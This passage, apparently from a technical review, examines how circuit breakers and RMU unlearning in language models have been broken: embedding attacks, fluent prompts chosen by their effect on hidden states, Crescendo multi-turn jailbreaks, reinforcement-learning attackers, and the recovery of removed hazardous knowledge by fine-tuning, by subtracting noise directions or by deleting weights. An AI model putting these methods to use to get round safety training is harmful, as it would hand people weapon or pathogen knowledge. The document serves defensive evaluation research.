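Schwinn and Geisler used the models, code and judge that Zou and colleagues published, and thanked them for help with the evaluation. They made three changes to the attack and did not tune any of them. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Embedding attack | Mistral-7B + circuit breakers | Llama-3 + circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 15.7 | 9.6 |
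| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100 | 100 |

The original attack's optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a step, moved each number in proportion to its gradient, which made the attack very sensitive to step size. If one number has a gradient of −0.001 and another has a gradient of −2, this rule moves the second 2,000 times as far as the first, so a step size that suits one is far too large or too small for the other. Schwinn and Geisler used only the sign of each gradient, so every number moves by the same amount.

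Circuit breakers may have made this problem worse. They often greatly increase the length (norm) of hidden states on harmful text, and a transformer rescales its states before using them. A nudge of length 1 at right angles to a state turns it by 11 degrees if the state has length 5, but by only 1 degree if it has length 50. Small changes to the input could then have very little effect on the output, which would leave the attacker with tiny gradients. No published evaluation appears to have tested this explanation on these models.

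The starting point matters because the attack optimises only the opening of the answer. The original attack started from the embeddings of one meaningless character, repeated many times. The models wrote the chosen opening, but then repeated that character over and over. The attack had met its objective, although the answer contained nothing harmful. Schwinn and Geisler started from a meaningful instruction instead, and kept the first one they tried.

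Finally, they had the model write an answer at 20 points during the attack, as in *Soft Prompt Threats*. The answers differ because the added vectors change during the attack. An answer from halfway through can also be better than one from the end, because a search that keeps improving the answer's opening may make the rest worse. Schwinn and colleagues had seen this kind of overfitting in their unlearning tests, where adding more vectors made the Harry Potter attack less successful.

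Repeated attempts raise the success rate a lot: if each answer independently had a 10% chance of being harmful, at least one of 20 would be harmful 88% of the time. Counting an attack as successful if any answer is harmful is reasonable when the attacker can read all the answers and keep the best one, but it means the 100% isn't directly comparable to the original 9.6%. The middle row of the table gives a fairer comparison, because better optimisation alone raised the success rate there, about fourfold on Mistral-7B and fivefold on Llama-3.

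### Did the judge get it right?

With 20 answers per request, the judge has 20 chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake, while missing one harmful answer usually doesn't change the result. Schwinn and Geisler checked some of its verdicts by hand. In 20 randomly chosen answers, they found one false positive, and other answers to the same request were harmful. In 20 answers that the judge had labeled harmless, they found three harmful ones. They concluded that the success rate was probably not overestimated.

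That is reassuring, but one error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 25%. The check also doesn't show how many requests counted as broken because of a single flagged answer.

A later study, *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025), gives more reason for doubt. The researchers attacked the embeddings of Llama-3 with 41 requests from HarmBench. They tried six configurations of the attack on each request, kept the most harmful answer and scored it with two judges, HarmBench's own and StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT grades answers on a scale, and the researchers counted a score above the midpoint as a success.

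| Attack success (%) | Llama-3 | Llama-3 + circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 100 | 90 |
| StrongREJECT judge | 90 | 29 |

Circuit breakers hardly helped according to the first judge, but according to the second they prevented about two thirds of the successful attacks. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge tends to base its verdict on the first few tokens, even if the rest of the answer is nonsense. A judge that does this is poorly suited to testing circuit breakers against this attack, because the attack optimises the opening of the answer and circuit breakers are supposed to make the text after it incoherent.

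There is good evidence that the embedding attack gets the model past the start of an answer nearly every time, but it is much less clear how often the whole answer is useful. Schwinn and Geisler's manual check suggests that complete harmful answers were common in their tests, while the 29% figure from StrongREJECT suggests they were a minority in the later tests. The two studies used different versions of the attack and different numbers of attempts, so both could be right. Even 29% is far above what Zou and colleagues reported.

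### When the search fails

An attack's success rate can be low because the defence left no working attack to find or because the search was poor, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Researchers in image recognition learned this over about a decade, as many defences that looked strong when published failed against better attacks. Schwinn and Geisler saw circuit breakers as part of that pattern.

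The near-perfect resistance was suspicious because the attack had no limits. In image recognition, an attacker who may change a picture as much as they like should always succeed, since they can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If such an attack fails, the cause is probably a faulty search rather than a strong defense.

Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that the argument is less conclusive for language models. A language model has to write a long harmful answer, rather than just output the label "dog" as a classifier does, and there is no guarantee that any set of vectors will make a particular model do so. In experiments, though, researchers have found very little that embeddings can't make a model write.

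The original results also suggested that the search was weak. The attack by Zou and colleagues succeeded on 92.1% of requests to the ordinary Mistral-7B but on only 80.4% of those to the ordinary Llama-3. Later attacks reached 100% on Llama-3 without circuit breakers. An attack that misses a fifth of the requests on an undefended model is too weak to measure a defence. Running the attack on an undefended model first is a simple check, although it wouldn't reveal a problem that only appears once the defence is in place.

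Simko and colleagues show that the attack's success depends heavily on its settings. By the HarmBench judge, the success rate against circuit breakers ranged from 27% to 54% across their six configurations, and it reached 90% only when they took the best result of the six for each request. The settings could also change which defence looked better. With one configuration, the attack succeeded by the StrongREJECT judge on 2% of requests to the circuit breaker model and 20% of requests to the rival model by Yousefpour and colleagues. With another, the rates were 12% and 2%.

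An attack with deep access to a model can still fail if it isn't optimised against the model's defence. Zou and colleagues also attacked Llama-3 by pushing its hidden states along a direction linked to refusal, which requires even more control over the model than setting its embeddings. This attack succeeded on 91.2% of requests without circuit breakers and 8.7% with them. They found the direction by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, and did not adjust it to produce the desired answer.

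A more recent experiment fits this explanation. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A fixed change to the hidden states recovered 99% of the hidden performance. When the researchers added rerouting to the password lock, the same method recovered −11%, meaning it made the model slightly worse. They limit their claim to fixed changes of this kind and note that embedding attacks optimised for each input do break circuit breakers.

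### What it adds for someone with the weights

Anyone who can set a model's embeddings could also fine-tune its safeguards away, so an embedding attack may not let them do anything new.

Embedding attacks may need fewer resources than fine-tuning. When Schwinn and colleagues compared the two on Llama 2, fine-tuning reached a success rate of 88.8% after 50 steps, and a universal embedding attack reached the same rate after 9. The embedding attack also used less memory and needed no examples of harmful answers.

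In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 21 open-weight models, including the Llama-3 circuit breaker model, with Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack and several kinds of fine-tuning. On models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the embedding attack made answers only mildly more harmful, while the most effective form of fine-tuning produced an average StrongREJECT score of 0.84 out of 1 across all the models. Each run of the embedding attack also used seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

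The studies probably disagree on how much compute the attack takes because they counted different things. A universal attack needs one search for all requests, while a tailored attack needs a new search for each. The comparison of effectiveness favoured fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each fine-tuning attack on each model, but only one for the embedding attack because it took so much compute. The results of Simko and colleagues varied so much with the settings that Hossain and colleagues could easily have missed a stronger embedding attack. The choice of judge also matters, because StrongREJECT gives high scores to specific and convincing answers rather than to a compliant opening.

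Fine-tuning is therefore at least as practical for someone who wants a harmful model for their own use, but an embedding attack may suit someone who wants to tamper with a model that other people will use. *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) describes an attacker who takes an open-weight model, inserts code that alters the embeddings before they reach the first layer, and distributes the result as a normal copy. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) describes a similar attack that changes only the embeddings of words that signal danger. It criticises platforms that distribute models for concentrating on the weights, which can be identical to the official ones, so comparing them would not reveal the tampering.

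Neither attack has much to do with circuit breakers in particular, but they show that the threat is somewhat broader than one person attacking a model on their own computer. A company might download a model because of its safety training and unknowingly offer customers a version in which that training no longer works.

### Can an embedding attack force any text?

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a successful attack is weak evidence of what a model knows if embeddings can make the model write anything. The researchers tested seven unlearning methods on TOFU and counted how many added vectors it took to force a given answer. The average was about three for models that had unlearned the facts, models that still knew them, and the original models, which had never seen them. The researchers found no statistically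 significant differences, but the counts varied so widely that they could have missed a modest one.

They then tried to make models write random characters, which no model could have memorised. One added vector made a model produce 150 of them, and ten vectors produced more than 400. With 94 possible characters, a random string of 150 contains about 1,000 bits, and one vector can hold 65,536. The attacker had in effect stored the text in the vector and used the model to read it out.

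The objection is decisive against tests in which the attack optimises for the same text it is meant to recover. An attacker who had to supply the whole harmful answer in advance would have no reason to attack the model. The objection is weaker against the attacks on circuit breakers, which optimise for an opening that agrees to help, so any instructions that follow have to come from the model. The same is true of the Harry Potter questions.

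Universal attacks further protect against this problem, because one small set of vectors can't easily contain the answers to many different questions. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used only universal attacks for this reason.

### What it says about a model behind an interface

Zou and colleagues called the embedding attack unrealistically strong. Schwinn and Geisler agree for models that people can reach only through an interface, but still recommend the attack as a sanity check. Every token has an embedding, so every text attack is also an embedding attack. If no set of added vectors could break a model, no added text of the same length could either. A model that fails the embedding attack may still resist text attacks, because the vectors that break it may be far from the embeddings of any real text.

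Optimised vectors usually aren't close enough to the embeddings of real tokens to be turned into a working text prompt. When Schwinn and colleagues replaced each optimised vector with the embedding of the closest real token, the attack stopped working. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) shifts the embeddings of the existing request instead of adding vectors. The shifts are so small that the visible text stays the same, so anyone who typed that text into a chat window would send the original request without the attack. A model can therefore fail badly under tiny changes to its embeddings that no user of a chat interface could make.

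The case for testing with embeddings anyway is that nobody can search all possible text. Che and colleagues point out that there are more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so a test with text can only show that a model is at least as vulnerable as the attempted attacks reveal. They compare the situation with building design, where engineers test for loads several times greater than they expect. An embedding attack similarly tests a model against a stronger attack than it is expected to face, and it is quick to run.

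Che and colleagues tested whether a model's weakness against embedding attacks predicts its weakness against text attacks. They used eight methods, including RMU, RepNoise and rerouting, to remove knowledge of biology from Llama-3. They saved eight versions of the model during each training run and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65. They then measured how much of the lost accuracy on the WMDP biology questions different attacks could restore. Models that were weak against the embedding attack also tended to be weak against the best of five text attacks.

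That is the best evidence that embedding attacks can be informative about text attacks, but it has limits. Many of the 65 models are successive versions from the same training run, so they are far from independent, and Che and colleagues do not treat the correlation as a formal statistical test. Attacks that tamper with the model correlated more weakly with a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers also ran a jailbreak test on nine versions of Llama-3. Developers had trained eight of them, including the circuit breaker model, to refuse harmful requests and the ninth to comply with them. The researchers found no clear correlation between tampering and text attacks in this test, which they attributed to the small number of models.

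A correlation across models also doesn't measure how weak any one of them is. The best rerouting model in the unlearning test scored 26% on the biology questions, about the same as guessing. The best text attack raised this to only 28%, while the best attack that tampered with the model raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. Judging by the tampering result alone would greatly overstate what these text attacks could do.

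An embedding attack can produce text that works on other models by making the attacked model write jailbreaks. Schwinn and colleagues used a universal attack to make Llama 2 compliant, then asked it to write jailbreaks in ordinary language. With 200 attempts for each request, these succeeded on 43.6% of requests to aligned models. Without the attack, Llama 2 generally refused to write any. But the attacker could have used any other model willing to write jailbreaks, as PAIR already does. The experiment shows that a broken open-weight model can help attack a hosted one, which doesn't require the two to share a weakness.

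## Attacks written in ordinary text, 2024 to 2025

Attacks on embeddings pose little risk to a company that offers a model through a chat interface, because its users can only send text. Attacks written in ordinary text are a more serious problem. Between July 2024 and October 2025, several groups broke circuit breakers with text that anyone could have typed into a chat window. Some used the model's weights to find the text, while others only talked to the model.

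### A different opening sentence

In July 2024 Confirm Labs, the group that found the rise in refusals on OR-Bench, also attacked the Llama-3 model that Zou and colleagues had released. Attacks such as GCG usually search for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing to help. Confirm Labs tried four different openings as the target for a single harmful request. Two ordinary agreeable openings failed, and so did one that started as a refusal and then reversed itself. The fourth began directly with the first step of a plan, and with that target the search found a prompt that jailbroke the model.

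This is probably because a model with circuit breakers can output an agreement to help and still break down before it writes anything harmful. If the target includes the start of the actual answer, the search has to find a prompt that lets the model write at least a sentence of harmful text.

Confirm Labs broke the model easily with another attack, which chose prompts by their effect on hidden states. It first made a copy of the model that was more willing to give harmful answers, then searched for a prompt that made the original model's hidden states resemble the copy's. Suppose that partway through the network, the copy has the state (4, 3) on a harmful request and the original has (−3, 4). The squared distance between them is 7² + 1² = 50. One candidate prompt moves the original's state to (0, 5), which lowers the squared distance to 20, and another moves it to (3, 4), which lowers it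 to 2. The search keeps the second prompt and tries further changes to it.

The finished attack consists only of text, and it worked even when Confirm Labs required the text to be fluent. GCG usually produces strings of odd characters, which a provider can filter out by checking how improbable the text is. Fluent prompts are much harder to filter this way.

This result is a problem for circuit breakers because the attack targets the hidden states themselves, which the training was supposed to make useless on harmful requests. The trained model could evidently still produce usable hidden states when given the right words.

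Confirm Labs acknowledged that someone who has the weights and only wants harmful answers can fine-tune the model instead of searching for prompts. It searched for prompts because they can serve as training examples for better defences and help locate the vulnerable parts of a network. It also thought that prompts chosen by their effect on the middle layers might transfer better to other models.

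### Worst case and attacker effort

Another researcher objected that the experiment with different openings showed very little, because Confirm Labs had picked the opening on one request and then tested it on that same request. The attack also needs a person or a second model to write a plausible opening for each new request, and developers could train against such openings. The objector wanted to know how much work the defence adds for an attacker, which one success can't show. If circuit breakers made an attacker run GCG four times as often for each success, the objector would call that a very strong result against GCG.

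A third participant replied that circuit breakers are meant to withstand attacks, so they should be judged by their worst case, and a single failure is informative. Confirm Labs added that the failure had been easy to find. It also doubted that training against other openings would be simple, because there are so many and it knew of no model that had come close to resisting them all.

The two sides were judging different claims. Zou and colleagues call their method "attack-agnostic", which is a claim about every attack, so one counterexample refutes it. They also report that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of a fixed list of attacks by about 90%, and a single request that gets past the defense is almost no evidence for or against that figure.

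The added effort protects against some harms more than others. A standard GCG search runs for 500 steps with 512 queries at each step, according to Nasr and colleagues, so it makes 256,000 queries to find one short string, and four searches would make about a million. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon might accept that effort, because they need only one complete answer, which they can pass on. The effort would matter more to someone who wants thousands of different harassing messages and has to search again for each one, but a single prompt that works on many requests would remove most of it.

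The objector also warned that people often think they have jailbroken a model when they haven't. An attack may get fluent answers to easy requests and still fail on requests that need detailed knowledge, such as how to synthesise a drug. A single success is therefore good evidence only if someone has checked the answer carefully.

### People attacking over several messages

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to conversations with one message and one answer. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), Nathaniel Li, the lead author of the RMU paper, and several co-authors tested what happens when people can send more than one message. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attackers got past circuit breakers with jailbreaks they wrote by hand over several turns.

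Such an attacker needs no access to the model's weights and no computing power. They can read each answer, notice what the model will discuss and change their approach, which isn't possible with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts.

Nearly every attack in the original tests had a 0% success rate against Cygnet, the stronger model that combined circuit breakers with other methods. But according to a participant in the Confirm Labs discussion, someone jailbroke it within three hours. This is a single report without a success rate, so it shows only that Cygnet could fail.

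Some evidence from other defences suggests that automated tests underestimate how often human attackers succeed. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants attacked AI agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. At least one participant succeeded on each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while an automated search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each task and the search ran only once. Among the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The competition did not test circuit breakers.

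### The Crescendo attack

In a Crescendo attack, the attacker starts with harmless questions, refers back to the model's answers and moves a little closer to the real goal with each message. One conversation that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in July 2025 starts with how Finland defended itself against the Soviet Union in the Winter War. By the fourth message, it is about making Molotov cocktails.

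The researchers chose ten harmful goals that both the original Llama-3 and its circuit breaker version refused when asked directly. They automated the attack, with one language model writing the messages and another judging the answers. Each attempt lasted up to ten turns, and the attacker could go back and rephrase a message up to ten times. They made 20 attempts per goal on each model.

| Goal (attack success, %) | Llama-3 | Llama-3 + circuit breakers |
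|---|---|---|
| Manual for a Molotov cocktail | 55.6 | 7.1 |
| Blog post promoting self-harm | 68.8 | 38.5 |
| Methamphetamine recipe | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| Phishing email | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Converting a firearm to automatic fire | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| Guide to engineering a pathogen | 66.7 | 62.5 |
| All ten goals | 64.2 | 54.2 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast the 54.2% with the 3.8% average that Zou and colleagues reported, but the two tests used different requests and different judges. Comparing the two columns of the table is fairer. There, circuit breakers lowered the success rate by about a sixth, compared with nine tenths in the original tests.

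Even that one-sixth reduction is uncertain. Two goals, the Molotov cocktail and the self-harm post, account for about two thirds of it, and on the firearm goal the circuit breaker model did worse than the original. With at most 200 attempts per model, a ten-point difference is close to what chance alone could produce.

The 54.2% is a rough figure because the judge is another source of error. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it written criteria for each goal, but found that its verdicts did not always match their own definition of success. They also wrote the criteria without subject experts, so an attack counted as a success did not necessarily produce instructions that would work.

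For their closer analysis, the researchers carried out five attacks by hand against the circuit breaker model instead of using the automated attempts, and they checked each result against the criteria. All five attacks also work against the original model. In one of them, the Molotov cocktail conversation, a person needed only four messages to reach a goal that the automated attack had reached 7.1% of the time.

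### Why gradual conversations work

To find out why these conversations did not trigger the circuit breakers, Bullwinkel and colleagues used the classifiers they had trained to tell the hidden states of the harmful set from those of the retain set. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on single exchanges. The researchers ran the model on the final, harmful answer from each of the five conversations, keeping the answer unchanged but varying how much of the preceding conversation they included.

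The classifier labelled a larger share of the answer's tokens harmful when the answer followed only the last question than when it followed the whole conversation. Adding one earlier exchange usually reduced that share sharply, and adding more tended to reduce it further. With the full conversation, the model's hidden states were closer to those of ordinary text. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the share rose considerably in every case.

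The same words can have different hidden states because attention brings in information from the preceding text. A sentence about bottles and fuel has states like those in the harmful set when it follows a direct request for a weapon manual, but its states are more like those of a history lesson when it follows several paragraphs about Finnish military history. Circuit breaker training teaches the model to scramble only the states that resemble the harmful set. At each step the model is continuing what looks like an ordinary conversation, so the scrambling isn't triggered.

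In these five conversations, the hidden states behind a harmful output depended heavily on how the attacker had arrived at it. This challenges the main argument for the method. Zou and colleagues reason that these states are independent of the attack, so a developer only needs to cover the harmful outputs.

The attack generally still worked when Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted each conversation, including the model's earlier answers, into a single user message, and the classifier results were nearly identical. A defence that simply became stricter in long conversations could therefore miss this attack. The single-message version is impractical, though, because the attacker also has to supply the model's side of the conversation.

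They also blocked the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier answers, leaving it only the user's questions. In the methamphetamine conversation, the classifier then labelled more of the final answer as harmful, so the earlier answers had helped to make it look ordinary. Blocking them made much less difference in some of the other conversations, which suggests that the user's questions were the main reason those final answers looked ordinary.

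The explanation is plausible but not proven. The classifiers learned from single exchanges, and long conversations differ from those in many ways besides seeming less harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how far the classifiers measure the model's own representation of harm. The firearm conversation did not show the sharp drop, perhaps because the harmful set contained few similar examples. All five attacks succeeded. Comparing them with failed attacks would show more directly whether the shift in hidden states enables an attack to succeed.

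The original Llama-3 showed the same pattern, so the weakness isn't specific to circuit breakers. Refusal training also seems to depend on a request looking harmful in its context. Circuit breakers were supposed to do better because they act on the answer, even when the model hasn't refused the request.

### An attacker that learns

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported that an attack using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of examples of correct answers, had a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. In the original tests, GCG had succeeded on at most 11.2% of requests.

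The attacker was a language model without safety training. It wrote a prompt, sent it to the defended model, and received the answer and a score. It then used both to write a better prompt. The session ended after a few rounds, and the best score counted as its result.

PAIR also has a language model rewrite prompts, but here the attacker's weights changed between sessions. The training method compares each session's score with the average for its group. If four sessions score 1, 2, 2 and 7, the average is 3, so training makes the attacker more likely to write what it wrote in the session that scored 7 and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. Over many sessions, it learns what works against this particular defence. The attacker also received the part of the circuit breaker paper that explains the method.

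For circuit breakers, the score combined the verdict of HarmBench's judge with a measure of how likely the defended model was to write a chosen harmful text. The likelihood measure helps the attacker early on by showing which failed prompts came closer to succeeding. A yes-or-no judge alone would give them all the same score.

An attacker trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues saw this with another defence, where the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times. They say they checked all the attacks by hand to rule out such errors, which makes the 100% figure more credible than one from an automatic judge alone.

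The attack needed more access than a chat window gives, because computing the score required the probability that the defended model assigned to a text the attacker chose. Anyone can calculate this for an open-weight model like those of Zou and colleagues, but many interfaces show only the output. An attacker could still run the search on an open copy and paste the finished prompt into a hosted version of the same model. Without a copy, they would have to guide the search using only the model's answers, and the result does not show how well that would work.

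It also doesn't show how much effort a successful attack takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left effort out of their assessment and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of GPUs should not count as secure. Computer security usually applies the same standard, judging a defence by whether an attack exists. But the objector in the Confirm Labs discussion wanted to know how much harder circuit breakers make an attack, and that can't be determined from a 100% success rate without knowing the effort involved. The same attack succeeded 98% of the time against a model protected only by a specially optimised safety prompt, but one defence may have taken much longer to break than the other.

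### Did circuit breakers train on attacks?

Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with other defences that train against existing attacks. They write that all of these defences generate adversarial examples and include them in training. They explain the failures with a finding from image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect models against new ones.

This description doesn't fit circuit breakers well. Zou and colleagues trained on harmful requests and answers, not on jailbreak prompts, and they present the method as an alternative to training on attacks. The description is accurate in two smaller respects, though neither amounts to training on attacks in the sense that Nasr and colleagues describe. Zou and colleagues used known attacks to choose their settings, and they included harmful answers with no request before them, to imitate a model whose refusal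 has already failed.

The main criticism still holds because it applies to any fixed training set, including one of harmful text. The Crescendo conversations seem to reach harmful answers through hidden states that the harmful set does not cover. Nasr and colleagues say that the only training known to give real robustness searches for new attacks while the model is learning, and that even this protects only against the kinds of attack it searches for. The circuit breaker procedure does no such search, and its harmful set stays the same as the model changes.

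Their criticism of how researchers test defences also holds. Zou and colleagues did optimise attacks against the finished model, which is a better test than replaying old prompts. But they used general attacks such as GCG without adapting them to circuit breakers. The attacks that later succeeded either aimed for something other than an agreeable opening to the model's reply or adjusted to its previous answers.

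### Tests from 2026

By May 2026, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which studies a related kind of defence, had called adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". Researchers still test circuit breakers with standard attacks, however, and the results can look excellent. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) compared their defence with circuit breakers on Llama-3. GCG succeeded on none of 100 requests when they optimised it directly against the circuit breaker model, and none of 1,900 prompts optimised on other models worked either.

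However, that model was barely usable on sensitive subjects. It gave garbled answers to 77.1% of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, compared with 22.1% for the Mistral version. Its refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts was 48.6 points lower than the original model's, which would look like an improvement if only refusals were counted. It lost just 0.18 points on the conversation test MT-Bench. Wertheizer and colleagues therefore propose reporting the share of garbled answers separately. Their figures may reflect this particular training run more than circuit breakers in general, but they show that a model can resist GCG completely and still give garbled answers to harmless prompts.

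Gradual conversations remain a problem for X-Boundary, a newer method from Lu and colleagues that builds on circuit breakers. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B on 400 examples that each contained a single request. GCG's success rate fell from 18.6% to 12.8%, but Crescendo's rose from 56.0% to 64.0%. Replayed messages from the human jailbreak study of 2024 succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% on the original model. These messages couldn't adapt to the new model's answers, so a live attacker would probably do better. Averaged over seven multi-turn attacks, the success rate barely changed, going from 59.9% to 60.9%.

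These figures need some caution because Li and colleagues list the same seven baseline results, to two decimal places, for Llama-3.1-8B and a much larger Qwen model. One set is presumably a copying error. Still, one would expect the lack of protection if the hidden states in a gradual conversation differ from those in the training examples. Developers can add such conversations to the harmful set, but this increases over-refusal, as Lu and colleagues measured.

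## Attackers who can change activations or weights

Attacks in ordinary text show that a model with corrupted hidden states can still write harmful answers, but not whether the training removed any knowledge or only blocked access to it. Someone who has the weights can test this more directly by changing the hidden states during a run or by training the model further. An attacker may need only minutes to restore access to blocked knowledge, but needs data and some expertise to reteach the model knowledge that was removed.

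Most of the evidence concerns RMU, because its developers aimed to remove knowledge and published a multiple-choice test, WMDP, that measures how much is left. Researchers have mostly tested circuit breakers and RepNoise by measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to make the model comply with harmful requests again.

### Recovery or relearning?

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, count information as removed only if nobody can get it back through fine-tuning, probing or any other strategy. No method could meet this standard if it were taken literally, since anyone with the right texts can teach a model new facts. For example, when RMU's developers restored a model's accuracy by fine-tuning it on RMU's own harmful set, the fine-tuning may have recovered knowledge still in the model or taught it again from those texts.

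In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues make this objection to the field in general. They found that some tests of unlearning add substantial new information to the model, which makes it hard to blame a poor result on the unlearning method.

Training on unrelated data can't teach a model the missing facts, so if accuracy on hazardous questions returns anyway, the knowledge must already have been in the weights. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) based their tests on this reasoning in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They count unlearning as a failure if someone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that contains little or no information about the removed subject.

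The RMU version of Zephyr-7B, as released by its developers, answered 29.9% of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Fine-tuning it on ten texts from a collection of general biology papers that excludes the hazardous subjects raised its accuracy to 61.6%. Its score on the general knowledge test MMLU changed by less than two points.

The gain is about 400 more correct answers. Ten texts of at most 1,024 tokens each could hardly have taught the model 400 facts, even if they had been about the right subject. They were also plain texts, so the model can't have learned the multiple-choice format from them. With 1,000 such texts, accuracy recovered completely.

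Training on texts about other subjects can undo RMU. This may be because RMU also disturbs the hidden states on some ordinary biology texts, as the conversations described below suggest. The disturbance makes the model worse at predicting the next word, so training it to predict such texts rewards it for disturbing its hidden states less.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on other such facts that had no direct connection to the first. They tried this attack on RMU, gradient ascent and training with false facts. For knowledge from the model's original training, the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, with every method that had preserved its performance on other tasks.

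The 88% figure is a share of the original accuracy, which includes lucky guesses. A model that had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% and then recovered to 88% of its original accuracy would score 56.7%, regaining about 78% of what it had lost. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, also reversed unlearning with small sets of loosely related text, and found that public medical articles could be enough to make an unlearned model produce harmful output.

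### Taking the noise out again

An attacker can also repair the hidden states while the model runs, without changing the weights. Arditi and Chughtai (2024) tried this in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal project that took a few days. They gave the same hazardous prompts to Zephyr-7B and its RMU version and compared the hidden states at the last token. The states were similar until layer 8, where those of the RMU model suddenly became much longer and pointed in a different direction. This fits the design of RMU, which trains the states at that point towards one long random vector.

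If every hazardous text gets roughly the same vector added to its states, one can estimate that vector by averaging the difference between the two models, and then subtract it. With r for the estimated direction, scaled to length 1, the repaired state is

h_repaired = h − (h · r) r

In the earlier example, RMU added (60, 80) to the hidden states (1, 2) and (2, 1), which gave (61, 82) and (62, 81). Here r is (0.6, 0.8). For the first token, h · r is 102.2, and the formula leaves (−0.32, 0.24). For the second, h · r is 102, and the formula leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the two tokens are easy to tell apart again.

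Applying the formula to the original states (1, 2) and (2, 1) gives the same two results, so the repair removes the noise completely. The only other thing it removes is the original states' component along r, which is half of a two-dimensional vector but a tiny part of one with thousands of dimensions.

With this repair, Arditi and Chughtai recovered about 71% of the accuracy that RMU had removed in biology and 45% in computer security. The repaired model also wrote coherently again, but it didn't always recover the original's knowledge. When they asked for a mutation that makes flu resistant to a common antiviral drug, the original model named one and the RMU model produced little but blank lines. The repaired model answered that no such mutation was known.

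They concluded that RMU has a shallow effect, which fills the hidden states with noise, and a deeper one, which keeps some knowledge out of reach even after the noise is removed. They suspected that RMU turns neurons that used to supply hazardous knowledge into sources of noise, so their old contribution is lost. Their first experiments to test this were inconclusive.

The deeper part now looks doubtful. Łucki and colleagues estimated a separate direction for each layer instead of one for the whole network, and biology accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. Repairing only the three layers that RMU trains was enough. Computer security accuracy rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, close to the original 42.6%. So the single direction had probably missed some of the noise. The directions can't contain the answers, because they are the same for every question.

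The attack works best when the attacker can compare the RMU model with the original. Without the original, Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions by comparing the RMU model's states on hazardous and harmless text, and recovered between 52.5% and 54.6% in biology. Lacking the original is a modest obstacle, since an attacker can also fine-tune the RMU model until the knowledge returns and use the result as a substitute.

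### Easier to undo than refusal training

Łucki and colleagues ran the same attacks on two other versions of Zephyr-7B. They trained one with NPO, an unlearning method related to gradient ascent. They trained the other with DPO, a common form of refusal training, to prefer refusals over answers on hazardous subjects. The table shows percentage accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

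| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from middle layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Removing directions from hidden states | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous texts | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated texts | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Adding an optimised prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

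Every attack except the attempt to read answers from middle layers recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the one with refusal training. This counts against RMU, which was meant to protect against attackers who get past refusals. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because RMU did less damage to the rest of the model. Its MMLU score was 57.1%, compared with 52.1% for NPO and 49.7% for DPO, so some of the knowledge that the attacks failed to recover from the other two may have been lost through general damage. Łucki and colleagues read the NPO results as a sign of deeper unlearning and suggest combining gradient ascent with methods that act on hidden states.

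The last row of the table is good evidence of a block. The researchers identified weights that mattered on hazardous text but not for general knowledge, 0.9% of all weights in the RMU model, and deleted them. Accuracy rose by 24 points. Deleting weights can't add facts to a model, so those weights must have been keeping it from using what it knew.

### RMU as a switch

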